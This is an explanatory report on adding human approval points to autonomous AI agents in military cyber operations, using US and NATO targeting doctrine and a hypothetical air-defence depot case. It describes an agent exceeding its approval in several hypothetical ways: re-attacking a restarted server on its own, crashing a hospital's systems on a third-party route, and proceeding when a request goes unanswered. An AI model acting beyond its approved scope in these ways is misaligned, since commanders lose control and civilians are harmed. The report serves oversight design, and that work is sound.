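# Human approval points in autonomous cyber operations, modelled on the military targeting cycle

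## What a cyber agent does and what it means to approve a step

A human approval point is a step in an operation that an AI system may not take until a named person with the authority to approve it has done so. In military cyber operations, the clearest example is entering an enemy network. If an AI agent working for one side in a war finds a way into a network belonging to the other side's armed forces, someone must decide whether it may enter before it does. Armed forces make the equivalent decision about bombs and missiles through the targeting cycle, an established six-phase process by which a joint force (one drawn from several services) sets aims, develops and approves targets, assigns means, acts and assesses the result. How much of that process can govern an agent depends on what the agent does and on exactly what a person agrees to when approving one of its steps.

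An agent here is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using software tools and choosing each next step itself. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* (2026) contrasts such systems with those that mainly assist a human operator. An assistant needs no separate approval point, because nothing happens until the operator acts on its suggestion. An agent can act without the operator, so a person no longer has a chance to stop and think before each step unless someone deliberately adds an approval point.

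Autonomy in cyber operations is older than today's language models. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) begins its history of the subject with a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, where competing systems found, repaired and exploited software flaws without human help. Those systems could handle only the file formats and classes of flaw that the contest allowed. Agents built on large language models are much less limited. At first they needed purpose-built frameworks to complete a multi-stage attack, but the newest models can increasingly complete one across several machines without that help. In 2025, AI ran most of a real espionage campaign. Dotterrer and colleagues, who work at the US Army's cyber research institute at West Point, use the term "control deficit" for the gap between what agents can do and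 people's means of governing them. An approval point is about the simplest tool for narrowing that gap.

### The loop

In general, an agent surveys what it can see, finds a weakness, uses it to gain entry, looks around inside, moves to further systems, and eventually collects data or causes an effect. It repeats the earlier steps along the way, because each move lets it see different machines, which it has to survey for another weakness and another way in. An agent that reaches its target in four moves has surveyed at least four times, and it could not have planned the fourth move in any detail before making the third.

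According to *LLM agents security duality* (2026), earlier automation mostly executed workflows that people had fixed in advance, and it adapted only when people rewrote the rules. Agents revise their actions as observations and intermediate results change. An approver can read a fixed script in full, and approving it approves every step. With an agent, the approver initially sees only a goal and perhaps a first move, because the rest of the plan does not exist yet. Either the approver agrees to the goal and sets limits on how the agent may pursue it, or the agent has to come back for approval of later steps.

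### The depot and the hosting firm

In a hypothetical armed conflict, a commander wants to disable the scheduling server of an enemy air-defence supply depot for 12 hours, and gives the job to an agent. The agent finds a route through a commercial firm that rents out computing capacity to 40 civilian customers, including a hospital. Neither side owns the firm's network, which makes it a third-party network, or "gray" cyberspace in US doctrine. Along the way, the agent finds a second server that seems to serve the depot but isn't on any target list.

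The target is realistic. *US used cyber weapons to disrupt Iranian air defenses during 2025 strikes* (The Record, 2026) cites officials who said that American operators helped to keep Iran from firing surface-to-air missiles at US aircraft in June 2025 by hitting an "aim point", a mapped node on a network such as a router or a server. That spared them the harder work of breaking into a military system at one of the fortified nuclear sites. The officials would not identify the device, but they described a node that the attackers, who had intelligence from the National Security Agency, had already mapped. In the depot case, the agent maps the network as it goes, and the commander learns that a hospital shares the route only if the agent, or somebody checking on it, finds out. An expert quoted in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) raised the same worry about the Army's planned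 offensive agents, accepting that the target may well be hit and then asking, "But what path will it take?"

### Exploitation and attack

US doctrine sorts the agent's steps into two classes. The public wording comes from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Cyberspace Operations* (2018). A revision followed in December 2022. It is unclassified, but only holders of a Defense Department access card can read it, according to DefenseScoop's *New DOD doctrine officially outlines and defines expeditionary cyberspace operations* (2023). Some of its content is public in Hillebrand and Ault's *Strategic Cyberspace Operations Primer* (2023), an Army War College teaching text that draws on the revision but is not itself doctrine.

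Cyberspace exploitation, in the 2018 edition, means intelligence work, manoeuvre, information collection and other preparation in adversary or third-party networks, so long as none of it creates the effects of an attack. It includes mapping a network and gaining and keeping access. Cyberspace attack means actions that noticeably degrade, disrupt or destroy something in cyberspace, or that manipulate systems or data so as to cause a comparable denial in the physical world. The law of war uses the word "attack" more narrowly, so a commander can order a cyberspace attack that a lawyer would not class as an attack. Exploitation often works only while nobody notices it, whereas the users of an attacked system usually find out eventually because something has stopped working.

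By these definitions, nearly the whole loop in the depot case is exploitation. That includes the passage through the hosting firm, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff count access to intermediary links and nodes as exploitation. The last step is an attack of the type called "disrupt", which means denying a target completely but temporarily, normally with a start and a stop time. If the commander had wanted the server to run at half capacity, the order would have been to "degrade" it and would have had to give a percentage.

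The definitions classify an action by its effect, but a person has to approve the action before that effect is known. Suppose the agent's entry crashes some of the hosting firm's machines and the hospital loses access to its patient records for an afternoon. Exploitation covers only actions without attack effects, so on a plain reading this step counts as an attack, even though nobody ordered the crash. Someone who agrees to "just let it look around" is therefore relying on a prediction that looking around will break nothing.

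Some exploitation is also hard to distinguish from attack. Hillebrand and Ault describe exploitation as "attack-specific preparations" when the action has no possible explanation or purpose except to enable a later attack. Entering the hosting firm would not meet that test, since a spy might do the same. Placing the shutdown tool on the depot's server probably would. That step is still exploitation because the server is still running, but an approver who approves it as routine intelligence work has allowed most of an attack to go ahead.

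### The five parts of an approval

The statement "the commander approved the operation" does not establish whether the commander knew a hospital was involved. To bind an agent, an approval must specify five things: what the person is approving, who that person is, what evidence they are relying on, how long the permission lasts, and what voids it.

An order to disable the scheduling server for 12 hours specifies the target and the effect but not the route, so the agent will choose the route itself. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want commanders and their staffs to understand clearly which actions their current mission order authorises. Applying this to an agent means writing orders that cover individual steps. The order would say, for example, that the agent may enter the hosting firm's systems but may not open any customer's data or go further than the connection to the depot.

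The person at the screen may not have the authority to approve a step. In the 2018 doctrine, standing orders cover most security work and the first defensive moves on the military's own networks, while action in foreign cyberspace requires a separate mission authority. Hillebrand and Ault add that the authorities an operation needs may vary with its phase. An operator on shift could therefore have the authority to let the agent map the hosting firm but not to let it stop the depot's server. Both requests might appear in the same window with the same button, so whoever builds the system has to make it send them to different people.

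For ordinary software, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an approval request display the action, the agent's reason for it, what will change, and how to undo it. That list seems sensible for an agent that sends emails, but in the depot case the agent may supply all four items. An approver who reads only the agent's account will learn about the hospital only if the agent noticed it. At least some of the evidence should come from elsewhere, such as a customer list that intelligence staff have compiled independently.

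An approval should specify both how long the server should stay down, in this case twelve hours, and how long the permission lasts. The permission may need to expire quickly, because the agent can lose access whenever someone reconfigures a machine along the route, and a network approved as a target on Monday may have changed by Thursday. The agent also needs instructions for what to do while it waits for an answer. When a request goes unanswered, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that the system ask again, proceed with a safe default, or abort. An agent paused inside the hosting firm has no obviously safe default, since staying risks discovery and leaving may lose the way in. Whichever option designers choose, they must not count silence as approval, because the approval point would then only delay the operation.

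The conditions that void an approval are perhaps the part people most often leave out. Cyber tools depend on detailed assumptions about the target. Hillebrand and Ault's examples include the operating system, the software version, which other programs are running when the tool activates, and even the hardware's serial number. Each assumption can also serve as a voiding condition. If the depot has moved its scheduling to a new machine since the commander approved the step, the approval no longer applies.

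The approval does not cover the second server, so the agent may not touch it. But suppose that server is a backup that takes over the depot's scheduling whenever the main server fails. Shutting down the main server would then achieve too little to justify any risk to the hosting firm's 40 customers. A discovery about a machine the agent has no permission to affect can therefore void the permission it does have. An approval that lists only changes to the target itself as grounds for voiding it would not cover this case.

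### Approval, watching and checking afterwards

People use "oversight" for several arrangements, which can be quickly distinguished by what happens if the supervisor does nothing. At an approval point, the agent waits. If the supervisor has only a veto, the agent goes ahead. Under monitoring without a veto, the supervisor can see what the agent is doing but cannot stop it. A later audit can establish who was responsible and correct the next operation, but it comes after the server has already been down for 12 hours.

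A human is "in the loop" if they must agree before the system acts, and "on the loop" if they watch it act and can stop it. These terms describe a single step better than a whole operation. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) treats autonomy as a setting that operators can adjust for each task and each tool. The setting is in the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. The commander in the depot case could be on the loop while the agent surveys and in the loop when it is about to shut the server down.

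Official usage is looser than this. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said all its agents' work is currently "human-in-the-loop". According to the same article, personnel watch agents perform routine tasks, each team of agents checks in with its human team daily, and a governance board decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised. Watching is on the loop if the watcher can intervene. The board's decision looks like a standing approval, meaning permission given in advance for a class of actions within stated limits. The daily check-in is neither. Eubank also said that an agent could do in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months, so at that rate an agent could do three months of human work between check-ins. Some steps may well wait for a person's agreement,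 but the public description doesn't establish that they do.

No general Pentagon rule on autonomous weapons requires a stricter use of the phrase "human in the loop". Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which covers such weapons, does not apply to autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the phrase never appeared in the version in force before the 2023 revision.

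The value of a veto or an audit depends on whether anyone can repair the damage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reserves hard stops for irreversible or high-stakes actions and lets an agent take recoverable ones if it notifies the user, who can then undo them. In *SecODD*, Kang, Yun and Choi (2026) would authorise autonomous cyber defence only where its actions are bounded, interruptible, recoverable and reconstructable from evidence. Defenders have a fair chance of meeting those conditions because they run the machines and can roll them back. But if an agent deletes a hospital's records on a hosting firm's equipment, its supervisors can't count on restoring them and may not even learn that they are gone.

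The escalation trigger, one of the patterns in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, is a middle option. The agent runs alone until it meets a specified sign of risk, then stops and asks a human. Whether it would stop at the second server depends on how the trigger is specified. A trigger for "any machine not on the target list" would stop it there, but one for "low confidence" might not if the agent is quite sure that the server belongs to the depot.

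Builders of offensive agents have mostly left out approval gates. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) puts 17.0% of offensive systems at levels of autonomy that keep some form of approval gate, compared with 85.7% of defensive ones. These figures are weak evidence of what armed forces would field, since the offensive agents often ran in sandboxes, closed test environments where a mistake harms nobody and there is little reason to ask for approval.

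## The military targeting cycle and the approvals inside it

Before a US joint force strikes a planned target, people at several levels approve the aim, the target, its priority, the forces and the attack itself. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* describes this process, which commanders must follow unless they judge that exceptional circumstances call for something else. The public edition dates from September 2018 and may be out of date. Current joint publications, like the newer cyberspace doctrine, are generally restricted to access-card holders (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2025).

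The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the six-phase cycle as neither time-constrained nor rigidly sequential, because staffs may carry out steps from different phases at once. An order for an agent to wait "until phase 4 is complete" would therefore be too vague to enforce. The order has to name the decisions the agent must wait for, such as validation of a specific server as a target and approval of the method for stopping it.

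### The six phases

The joint force commander starts the cycle by setting objectives and issuing targeting guidance. The guidance covers priorities, criteria for identifying targets, and the actions that forces may take against them. It also names anyone who may validate targets or approve the prioritised list on the commander's behalf. In the depot case, before anyone has proposed a server as a target, the commander decides that slowing the enemy's air-defence supplies is worth the effort, and perhaps that forces may disrupt the supply system but not destroy it.

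In phase 2, target development and prioritisation, analysts break a whole system, such as the enemy's air defences, into its components, and then into single targets and the parts that make them work. They study what a target does, how quickly the enemy could restore it, and whether something else could take over its function. If they had done this thoroughly for the depot, they might have found the second server before the agent did. A board then decides whether each proposed target is valid, and the commander's subordinates nominate the ones they want engaged.

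Phase 3 is capabilities analysis. Staff compare the available means of affecting the target, discard any that they cannot use, and estimate the consequences of the rest. Some means are unusable for legal or political reasons. For example, a weapon might work, but the force may have no authority for lethal action in the target's country. Nobody approves an attack in this phase, but its estimates limit what later approvals can cover. Each estimate applies to one means used on one target under particular conditions, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that even fairly minor variations can make it unreliable. If the agent abandons the hosting firm and finds another way in, the estimate for the first route is of little use for the second.

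The commander's main decision, in phase 4, is whether to approve the draft prioritised list, with or without changes, or reject it. The doctrine also describes this approval under phase 2, so the phases overlap even as written. Component commanders, who lead the air, land, maritime and other parts of the force, approve plans that assign units and weapons to the targets. They normally brief the joint force commander on the result and then issue orders. For the depot, the order would name the unit that runs the agent. It should probably also name the agent and its tools, since the commanders are choosing a means as well as a target.

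In phase 5, mission planning and force execution, units plan the action in detail and carry it out. Before acting, they check whether the target still contributes to the objective, whether they have located it accurately, and how the action will affect other friendly operations. They also need positive identification, meaning reasonable certainty at the time of action that what they are about to affect is the validated target. Someone with authority under the commander's guidance then decides to engage.

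In phase 6, combat assessment, staff judge what happened to the target and to civilians, and recommend whether to attack again. For cyberspace operations and other nonlethal actions, they may need days, weeks or months to establish whether the desired effect occurred. A recommendation to attack again still needs approval. If the depot's administrators restart the server after three hours and the agent shuts it down again, the agent has decided on its own to attack again, unless the original order covered repeated shutdowns.

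### The lists a target moves through

An entity is first nominated for development, and analysts open an electronic folder to record what they learn about it. Once the folder meets the required standard, the entity joins the candidate target list, which holds proposed targets awaiting validation. After validation, it moves to the joint target list if forces may engage it without special restrictions, or to the restricted target list if special restrictions apply. Components nominate targets from both lists for engagement in a set period. The staff merge these nominations into a draft of the joint integrated prioritised target list, and the commander approves the final version.

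Putting a target on the joint target list does not authorise anyone to attack it. Planners use even the prioritised list mainly to ration resources. They draw a line across the draft where they expect the available forces to run out, but those forces may never attack a target above the line and may attack one below it. A developer who loaded the joint target list into an agent as "machines you may shut down" would skip the commander's decision on priorities, the assignment of forces and the decision to engage.

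A restricted target is a valid target with conditions attached, such as consulting a particular agency first or not using cluster munitions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the example of mobile-phone towers that the adversary uses but friendly forces also need. Going beyond a restriction requires approval from the headquarters that set it, which may not be the one running the operation. The depot's server would probably be a restricted target if a friendly intelligence agency were reading its traffic.

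The no-strike list records objects and entities that international law or the rules of engagement protect, such as hospitals, schools, religious sites and the embassies of countries outside the conflict. These are not targets, so the no-strike list is not a target list. The intelligence directorate normally maintains it, while the operations directorate manages the joint and restricted target lists.

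Most things are on neither the no-strike list nor the target list, which causes a problem for an agent. An agent told only to avoid the no-strike list could treat the hosting firm's other 39 customers as permitted targets, while one allowed to touch only listed targets could not pass through the firm at all. Either rule would do less harm with a bomb, which travels mostly through empty air, but an agent affects every machine along its route. Commanders would need another list, of machines that the agent may pass through but not disrupt, and the 2018 doctrine doesn't include one among its standard lists.

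### Vetting and validation

Vetting is an optional check in which the intelligence agencies, at the joint force commander's request, assess whether a target is what the staff believe it to be. The Joint Chiefs of Staff intend it for targets that have a high risk of being mischaracterised or that may have a civilian use as well as a military one. They advise against vetting every target because that would strain the agencies and leave less time for the doubtful cases. At a minimum, the reviewers should include the CIA, the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency.

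The agencies' answer doesn't bind the commander. Vetting exists to clarify the risk and uncertainty about a target, "not to reduce or share in the risk of a strike". A commander who receives a doubtful reply may still go ahead, but can't later claim that the agencies approved the attack.

Validation is mandatory. A board or similar body checks that the target meets the commander's objectives and criteria and that engaging it would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. The joint force commander is ultimately responsible for the result, even after delegating the work. The commander's legal adviser, the staff judge advocate, reviews the selection of targets and the assignment of forces but does not make the decision. The doctrine is slightly unclear because it describes validation as a check on "vetted" candidates, although vetting is optional. The only workable reading is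 that a target needs validation whether or not the agencies have vetted it.

The distinction between vetting and validation matters when software supplies the evidence. Suppose the agent reports 95% confidence that the scheduling server belongs to the depot. Vetting produces that sort of information. It doesn't establish whether stopping the server serves the commander's objectives or complies with the law, so an approver who clicks "yes" because the number is high has not validated the target. The staff must also keep checking that targets remain valid as the situation and the plan change. Determining what a board would need to know about a computer on a network is harder than setting out the procedure.

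### Referral to the defence secretary or the president

Some targets are too sensitive for the joint force commander to approve alone. The combatant commanders, who lead the major US regional and functional commands, normally set the criteria for identifying these targets in their plans, orders or rules of engagement. A target may qualify if an attack would probably cause collateral damage, have political or diplomatic repercussions, create an environmental hazard, or turn public opinion against the operation. When a target qualifies, the joint force's operations directorate starts the sensitive target approval and review process, which takes the case to the defence secretary or the president.

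A target is referred upwards when its estimated collateral damage exceeds the theatre's threshold. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff do not allow a mechanistic or numeric process alone to decide whether to strike or refer a target. An agent can apply the threshold, but a person still has to consider cases that fall below it, such as a shutdown that looks harmless but would embarrass an ally.

In the depot case, the criteria for referral should cover the whole planned action, including the route through the hosting firm's machines. If those machines were in a neutral country, passing through them might cause a diplomatic crisis even if the shutdown went exactly to plan. Criteria that covered only the target, the depot's server, would let the operation through without referral.

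### Targets that will not wait

Deliberate targeting deals with planned targets. Forces attack some at a scheduled time and hold others "on call", with the action ready but no time set. Dynamic targeting deals with targets of opportunity, usually within the current 24-hour period. Some are already on a target list but not in the current plan. Others are unknown or unexpected, like the second server the agent comes across. The staff may act on such a target at once if it meets the requirements, or develop and validate it for a later cycle.

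The dynamic sequence is find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Sensors first detect something that may be a target, and the staff decide whether to pursue it, pass it to the deliberate process, keep looking or drop it. They then fix its position and positively identify it. If they lose it while tracking it, they will probably have to fix it again and may have to find it again. In the fourth step, also named "target", operations staff validate the target, check restrictions, estimate collateral damage, choose a means and obtain the decision to engage. The force then engages the target and makes a first assessment of the result. Planned targets also pass through this sequence, but for them the steps mostly serve to confirm, change or cancel earlier decisions.

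The Joint Chiefs of Staff give an example from Afghanistan, taken from an article by army officers. Combined Joint Task Force 180 had already given priority to a target in the Sami Ghar mountains and had used radio broadcasts and posters to warn civilians away from the area. On the night of 16 September 2003, its intelligence sources detected the target outside a remote village. Staff used imagery to make the collateral damage assessment that US Central Command required. The crew of an AC-130 gunship then identified the target and received clearance before firing, and the task force reported eight enemy dead. Doctrine writers naturally choose examples that went well, so the case is better evidence of what they expect than of what usually happens. They evidently expected the damage assessment, identification and clearance to take place even when the target had only just been detected.

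Preparation is shorter for a fleeting target. Analysts may know less about it than about a planned target, and they can stop gathering intelligence once they have enough to meet the operational and legal requirements. Staff can run several steps in parallel. However, the same general standards of diligence apply, and the "target" step still covers validation, the rules of engagement, the law of war, the no-strike list and an estimate of collateral damage. After the decision to engage, the people controlling the attack must keep watching for changes that might affect it.

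One passage in the doctrine could support a much faster procedure for agents, though it shortens approval rather than removing it. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons may find and fix a target almost at once, and the remaining steps may need only "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process". An agent that can both map networks and shut down servers is more like that aircraft than like a headquarters. But the aircraft in the Afghan case had a crew on board to identify the target, and it still needed clearance.

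The most urgent cases are time-sensitive targets, which threaten friendly forces or civilians, or offer a highly valuable opportunity that will soon pass. Only the joint force commander may validate a target as time-sensitive, after assessing and accepting the higher risk. To save time, the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend that the commander make as many decisions as possible in advance and give authority for the rest to the command post with the best information and direct communications to the crews.

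"Time-sensitive" and "sensitive" are separate labels, and a target can have both. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the example of a ballistic missile site where the expected collateral damage exceeds the criteria in the rules of engagement. Sensitive targets can arise in both dynamic and deliberate targeting, so urgency alone doesn't remove the need for referral.

The second server probably isn't a time-sensitive target. The agent may lose access to it within the hour, but a time-sensitive target must also be dangerous or highly valuable. The server calls for an ordinary decision about an unexpected target. The force may lose an opportunity if that decision takes too long, but this doesn't justify skipping validation.

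### What cyber operations add

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's cyberspace doctrine, also from 2018, applies the general targeting cycle to cyber operations. Some offensive missions, and some defensive ones that act outside US military networks, must also go through a separate procedure in the manual CJCSM 3139.01, *Review and Approval Process for Cyberspace Operations*. Because this procedure affects many parts of the targeting cycle, planners often adapt the cycle to suit the operation. The public doctrine gives the manual's title and general role but not the steps or who signs off, so outsiders can't tell how many approvals an operation against the depot would need.

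Planners also have to allow time to coordinate with other agencies, confirm that they have the right authorities, gain access to the target, and verify that the tool suits it. Much of this work comes before anyone can usefully approve the final action. An agent might shorten the search for access from months to hours, but that wouldn't make other agencies respond any faster.

The most distinctive check is the assessment of intelligence gain and loss. Attacking a system can destroy a source of information or reveal to the enemy that someone has been inside. Suppose the National Security Agency has been reading the depot's orders through the scheduling server. Twelve hours of disruption might deprive the agency of months of warnings about where the air-defence missiles are going. Its role in joint targeting includes assessing the quantity and quality of intelligence the force would lose by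 creating the desired effect.

In general targeting doctrine, a commander should consider this loss before deciding to engage. The intelligence agencies should also have a chance to raise their concerns again, especially if a long time has passed since validation. The cyberspace doctrine is stricter and requires an assessment, as far as practicable, before either manoeuvre or attack in enemy or third-party networks. Entering the hosting firm's network counts as manoeuvre, so the check should come before the agent enters, not just before it stops the server.

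The agent is also badly placed to perform this check itself. It can observe the machines around it, but it cannot see that another US agency or an ally is secretly using one of them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that the number of other organisations operating in cyberspace complicates the assessment even for people. Giving the agent a list of systems to avoid would help, but a list of friendly intelligence sources is dangerous to carry into an enemy network, so it would be safer to keep the list at headquarters and have the agent ask. Headquarters may answer that the operation should not happen at all, because the commander can use the assessment to compare the cyber operation with other ways of achieving the same objective.

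### NATO's version

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (AJP-3.9, 2021) uses a similar cycle. Its dynamic sequence adds a step, "exploit", between engage and assess. The 2021 edition added material on targeting in and through cyberspace. NATO covers cyberspace operations in a separate publication, AJP-3.20, much as the United States keeps its cyber doctrine separate from its targeting doctrine.

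The United States and NATO define a target differently. The United States defines it as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that a force is considering for engagement or other action. NATO's definition includes any area, structure, object, person or group against which a force can use lethal or non-lethal capabilities to create specific psychological or physical effects. The United States formally recorded that its definition is narrower and reserved the right to follow it in coalition operations.

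The hosting firm would probably fall outside the US definition unless it did something for the enemy, but it might fit NATO's. Being classed as a target could help the firm, because a board has to validate a target before anyone acts on it, while something that is merely on the route may receive no such scrutiny. However, in its reservation, Germany interprets the 2021 edition as limiting targets to the adversary's own entities, where the previous edition had covered all the actors in a commander's plan. On that reading, a neutral hosting firm would not be a NATO target either.

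NATO and the United States disagree more sharply over the no-strike list. Under the NATO text, a hospital that still treats patients keeps its protected status even if the enemy has put a command post inside. The United States holds that military use removes the protection, because otherwise an enemy could shield a military objective by placing it alongside a protected function. If the depot moved its scheduling onto a machine that also ran the hospital's patient records, NATO and US reviewers might disagree about whether the machine could be a target.

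NATO's approvals also involve more governments. The North Atlantic Council, the alliance's main political body, approves the rules of engagement and the sets of targets commanders may choose from. A host nation must consent to targeting activities on its territory. Vetting no longer appears in the 2021 edition because NATO treats it as a national responsibility. The edition requires a gender adviser to review targets before validation. The United States declined to endorse that requirement, citing its own requirement for intelligence, operations and legal reviews. A coalition that shared one agent would have to decide whose checks applied to each request, and the agent could not work that out from the target alone.

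### When each approval lapses

Under US doctrine, few of these approvals have a fixed expiry date. The prioritised list covers a set period, but most of the others are no longer justified once a relevant fact changes. Commanders and staffs are supposed to notice such changes themselves, whereas an agent's orders would need to specify which changes to look for.

| Approval | What it covers | Who decides | Main evidence | What should make it lapse |
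|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting guidance | Objectives, priorities, permitted actions and delegated authority | Joint force commander | Direction from the president and defence secretary; mission analysis | The commander revises it, or the operation enters a phase with different aims |
| Validation | A target's entry on the joint or restricted list | Joint force commander, or a board with delegated authority | Target folder, legal advice and any vetting results | The target's use changes, or it no longer meets the guidance, law or rules of engagement |
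| Going beyond a restriction | An action that the restricted list forbids | Headquarters that set the restriction | Reason for the restriction and for the exception | The action or the reason changes |
| Sensitive-target approval | The planned action against a sensitive target | Defence secretary or president | Expected collateral damage; political and other risks | The plan or its expected harm changes materially |
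| Prioritised list | Which targets have priority in a set period | Joint force commander or delegate | Component nominations and available resources | The period ends, or priorities change |
| Force assignment | Units and means for each target | Component commander, who normally briefs the joint force commander | Capabilities analysis, state of forces and estimates of harm | The unit, means or operating conditions change |
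| Time-sensitive status | Urgent treatment of a target and the higher risk involved | Joint force commander only | Threat or opportunity, weighed against risk to civilians and friendly forces | The threat or opportunity passes, or the acceptable risk changes |
| Cyber review | Certain offensive missions and defensive missions outside US military networks | Not public | Not public in full; planners also need an intelligence gain and loss assessment | Not public; a new route or target should at least prompt another check |
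| Decision to engage | Action against the target now | Person with authority under the commander's guidance | Positive identification, current validation and estimate of harm | The force loses track of the target, or the situation changes |
| Second attack | Another action after the first | Person with authority to order the engagement | Assessment of the first attack | New evidence shows that the first attack worked, or the target no longer matters |

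## Target validation when the target is a computer on a network

A bridge on a target list will almost certainly be in the same place when the aircraft arrives, but a computer can change more easily. Administrators can remotely give it a new address, move its work to another machine, or run a dozen virtual machines on it. Before a board can validate the depot's scheduling server as a target, the staff therefore have to decide whether "the scheduling server" means a physical machine, a network address, or the job of scheduling.

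### The physical, logical and persona layers

In their 2018 cyberspace doctrine, the Joint Chiefs of Staff divide cyberspace into three layers. The physical network layer consists of computers, storage devices, cables and radio links. Each has an owner and a location, so planners start with this layer to work out whose territory they would be acting in and which law applies. In the depot case, this layer contains the box in the server room.

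The logical network layer consists of programs, data, websites and the addresses that machines use to reach each other, such as IP addresses. One item in this layer may depend on several physical machines. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the example of a military website that has a single web address but runs on servers in several places. One computer can also run several virtual machines, which are simulated computers with their own addresses. Planners may therefore know a target's address without knowing where it is physically located. Only a cyber tool can engage a target in this layer.

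The cyber-persona layer consists of the accounts that people and programs use. One person may have several accounts, and several people may share one. At the depot, this layer would include the login of the officer who enters delivery times. A target description that stops at this layer is incomplete, because a force can engage a persona only through something in the logical or physical layer.

The choice of identifier determines what an approval covers. Ducheine and van Haaster (2014), in *Fighting Power, Targeting and Cyber Operations*, treat "cyber objects", such as addresses and operating systems, and "cyber identities", such as email accounts, as new kinds of target. Their example is a smartphone, which has one number that identifies the handset and another that identifies the user. If the user moves their SIM card to a new phone, an approval that specifies the user's number will cover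 the new phone, while one that specifies the handset's number will still cover the old phone, whoever has it now.

NATO's 2021 targeting doctrine classes each target as a facility, an individual, a virtual entity, equipment or an organisation, so a target need not be physical. The depot is a facility and its server is equipment, but the scheduling service that runs on the server could be a virtual entity. If the board validates the server, it has validated one machine, but if it validates the service, it has in effect validated whatever machines are running the service when the operation takes place.

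### What the target folder contains

The Joint Chiefs of Staff want the folder for a cyber target to include its hardware and software configuration, its IP address and relevant details from the persona layer. Staff use this information to show how the machine matters to the commander's objective and to choose a tool that will work on it.

NATO has five standards for the most basic stage of target development: identification, location, function, significance and description. At the intermediate stage, analysts learn enough about the target's function to propose it for validation. They don't finish gathering the information that planners need for an engagement, including any data that a particular weapon or tool requires, until the advanced stage. A board could therefore validate the scheduling server on good evidence about what it does while the folder still lacked the technical details that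 an agent would need to recognise it.

The target folder may contain even less information in a coalition operation. Member states keep control of their own cyber capabilities during NATO operations, and NATO accepts that its staff may have limited insight into how a state developed a target for an offensive cyber operation. The state must provide at least enough information for a legal review.

*Offensive Cyber for the Joint Force Commander* (Carter, Feick and Undersander, 2012) reported that the US military's target database at the time listed targets only by geographic position, which was little use to an operator whose target was a virtual network. The intelligence agencies knew about the problem and were working on it, so the database has presumably changed since.

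### How an approval comes to cover the wrong machine

Suppose the order authorises the agent to shut down the machine at a particular IP address. A week later, the depot's administrators install a new scheduling server and give the old address to a machine that runs the payroll for civilian staff. An agent that follows the order exactly will now stop the payroll and leave the scheduling running. A human operator who checked only the address would make the same mistake, though they might hesitate on seeing a list of salaries. The agent might notice the salaries too, but its order includes no instruction to stop in that case.

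An address can also cover more than the target. Some networks put a group of machines behind one public address, so they look like a single machine from outside. In the physical layer, the scheduling server might be one of six virtual machines on the same computer, and an approval to shut down that computer would cover all six.

Carter and colleagues, then three serving officers, compared a building with a router, a device that directs traffic between networks. Planners may leave a year or two between checks on a building on the target list. A router might receive a software upgrade three months after they identify it, which could make the tool developed for it useless. The officers worried mainly that the tool would stop working, but the same upgrade could also remove the features an agent was supposed to use to recognise the router.

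A safer order would describe the target by its function, in this case running the depot's scheduling, and treat the address, software and hardware as evidence. If the evidence conflicted, the agent would have to stop and ask, which would have saved the payroll machine. However, function is often the hardest feature to observe from outside, and an enemy can set up a decoy with the right name, the right software and a plausible list of deliveries. Requiring features from different layers to agree makes the agent harder to fool, but it also makes the agent stop more often, since administrators constantly change systems for innocent reasons.

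### Validation, identification and access

When an agent reports that it has "found the target", a supervisor may take this as the answer to three separate questions. Validation establishes whether it is lawful and useful to affect a computer of this kind, doing this job. Positive identification establishes whether the machine the agent is connected to now is that computer. The third question, access, is whether the agent may enter or pass through other machines to reach it.

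Whether the target is valid, whether the agent has reached that target, and whether it had permission for the route it took are separate questions, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the others. The board may have had good reasons to validate the scheduling server, but the agent may be connected to the payroll server instead. Or the agent may have identified the right server beyond reasonable doubt, but crossed a neutral country's network without permission to reach it.

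Smart (2011), writing in *Joint Targeting in Cyberspace* from the office of the US Air Force's Judge Advocate General, holds that the law of war makes both the commander and the operator responsible for identifying the intended target, establishing what it does and attributing it to a combatant, all as accurately as practicable. An agent inside the scheduling server can probably compare the server's configuration with the target folder and see what the server is doing. Attribution may depend on facts the agent can't see from there, such as whether the server belongs to the air-defence force or to a civilian haulier that also makes deliveries for the force.

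Smart found general targeting doctrine hard to apply to cyberspace in five areas. The first is positive identification, which is difficult because military and civilian users share so much of the infrastructure. The edition of the doctrine in force at the time didn't mention cyberspace. Smart still thought slight adjustments would be enough, and Ducheine and van Haaster also considered the targeting cycle suitable in principle. Both judgements predate agents based on language models, so they are weak evidence about operations in which software identifies the target.

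Access depends partly on whose network the agent is in. The Joint Chiefs of Staff class a network as enemy, or "red", cyberspace if an adversary owns or controls it. Control means being able to direct the network's operations to the exclusion of others, so merely having a presence there is not enough. The hosting firm would therefore remain a third party even if the depot were one of its customers. If the depot rented a whole virtual machine from the firm, that virtual machine might be red while the physical computer running it was gray. An order allowing the agent to operate "in enemy networks" would leave it unclear how far the agent could go.

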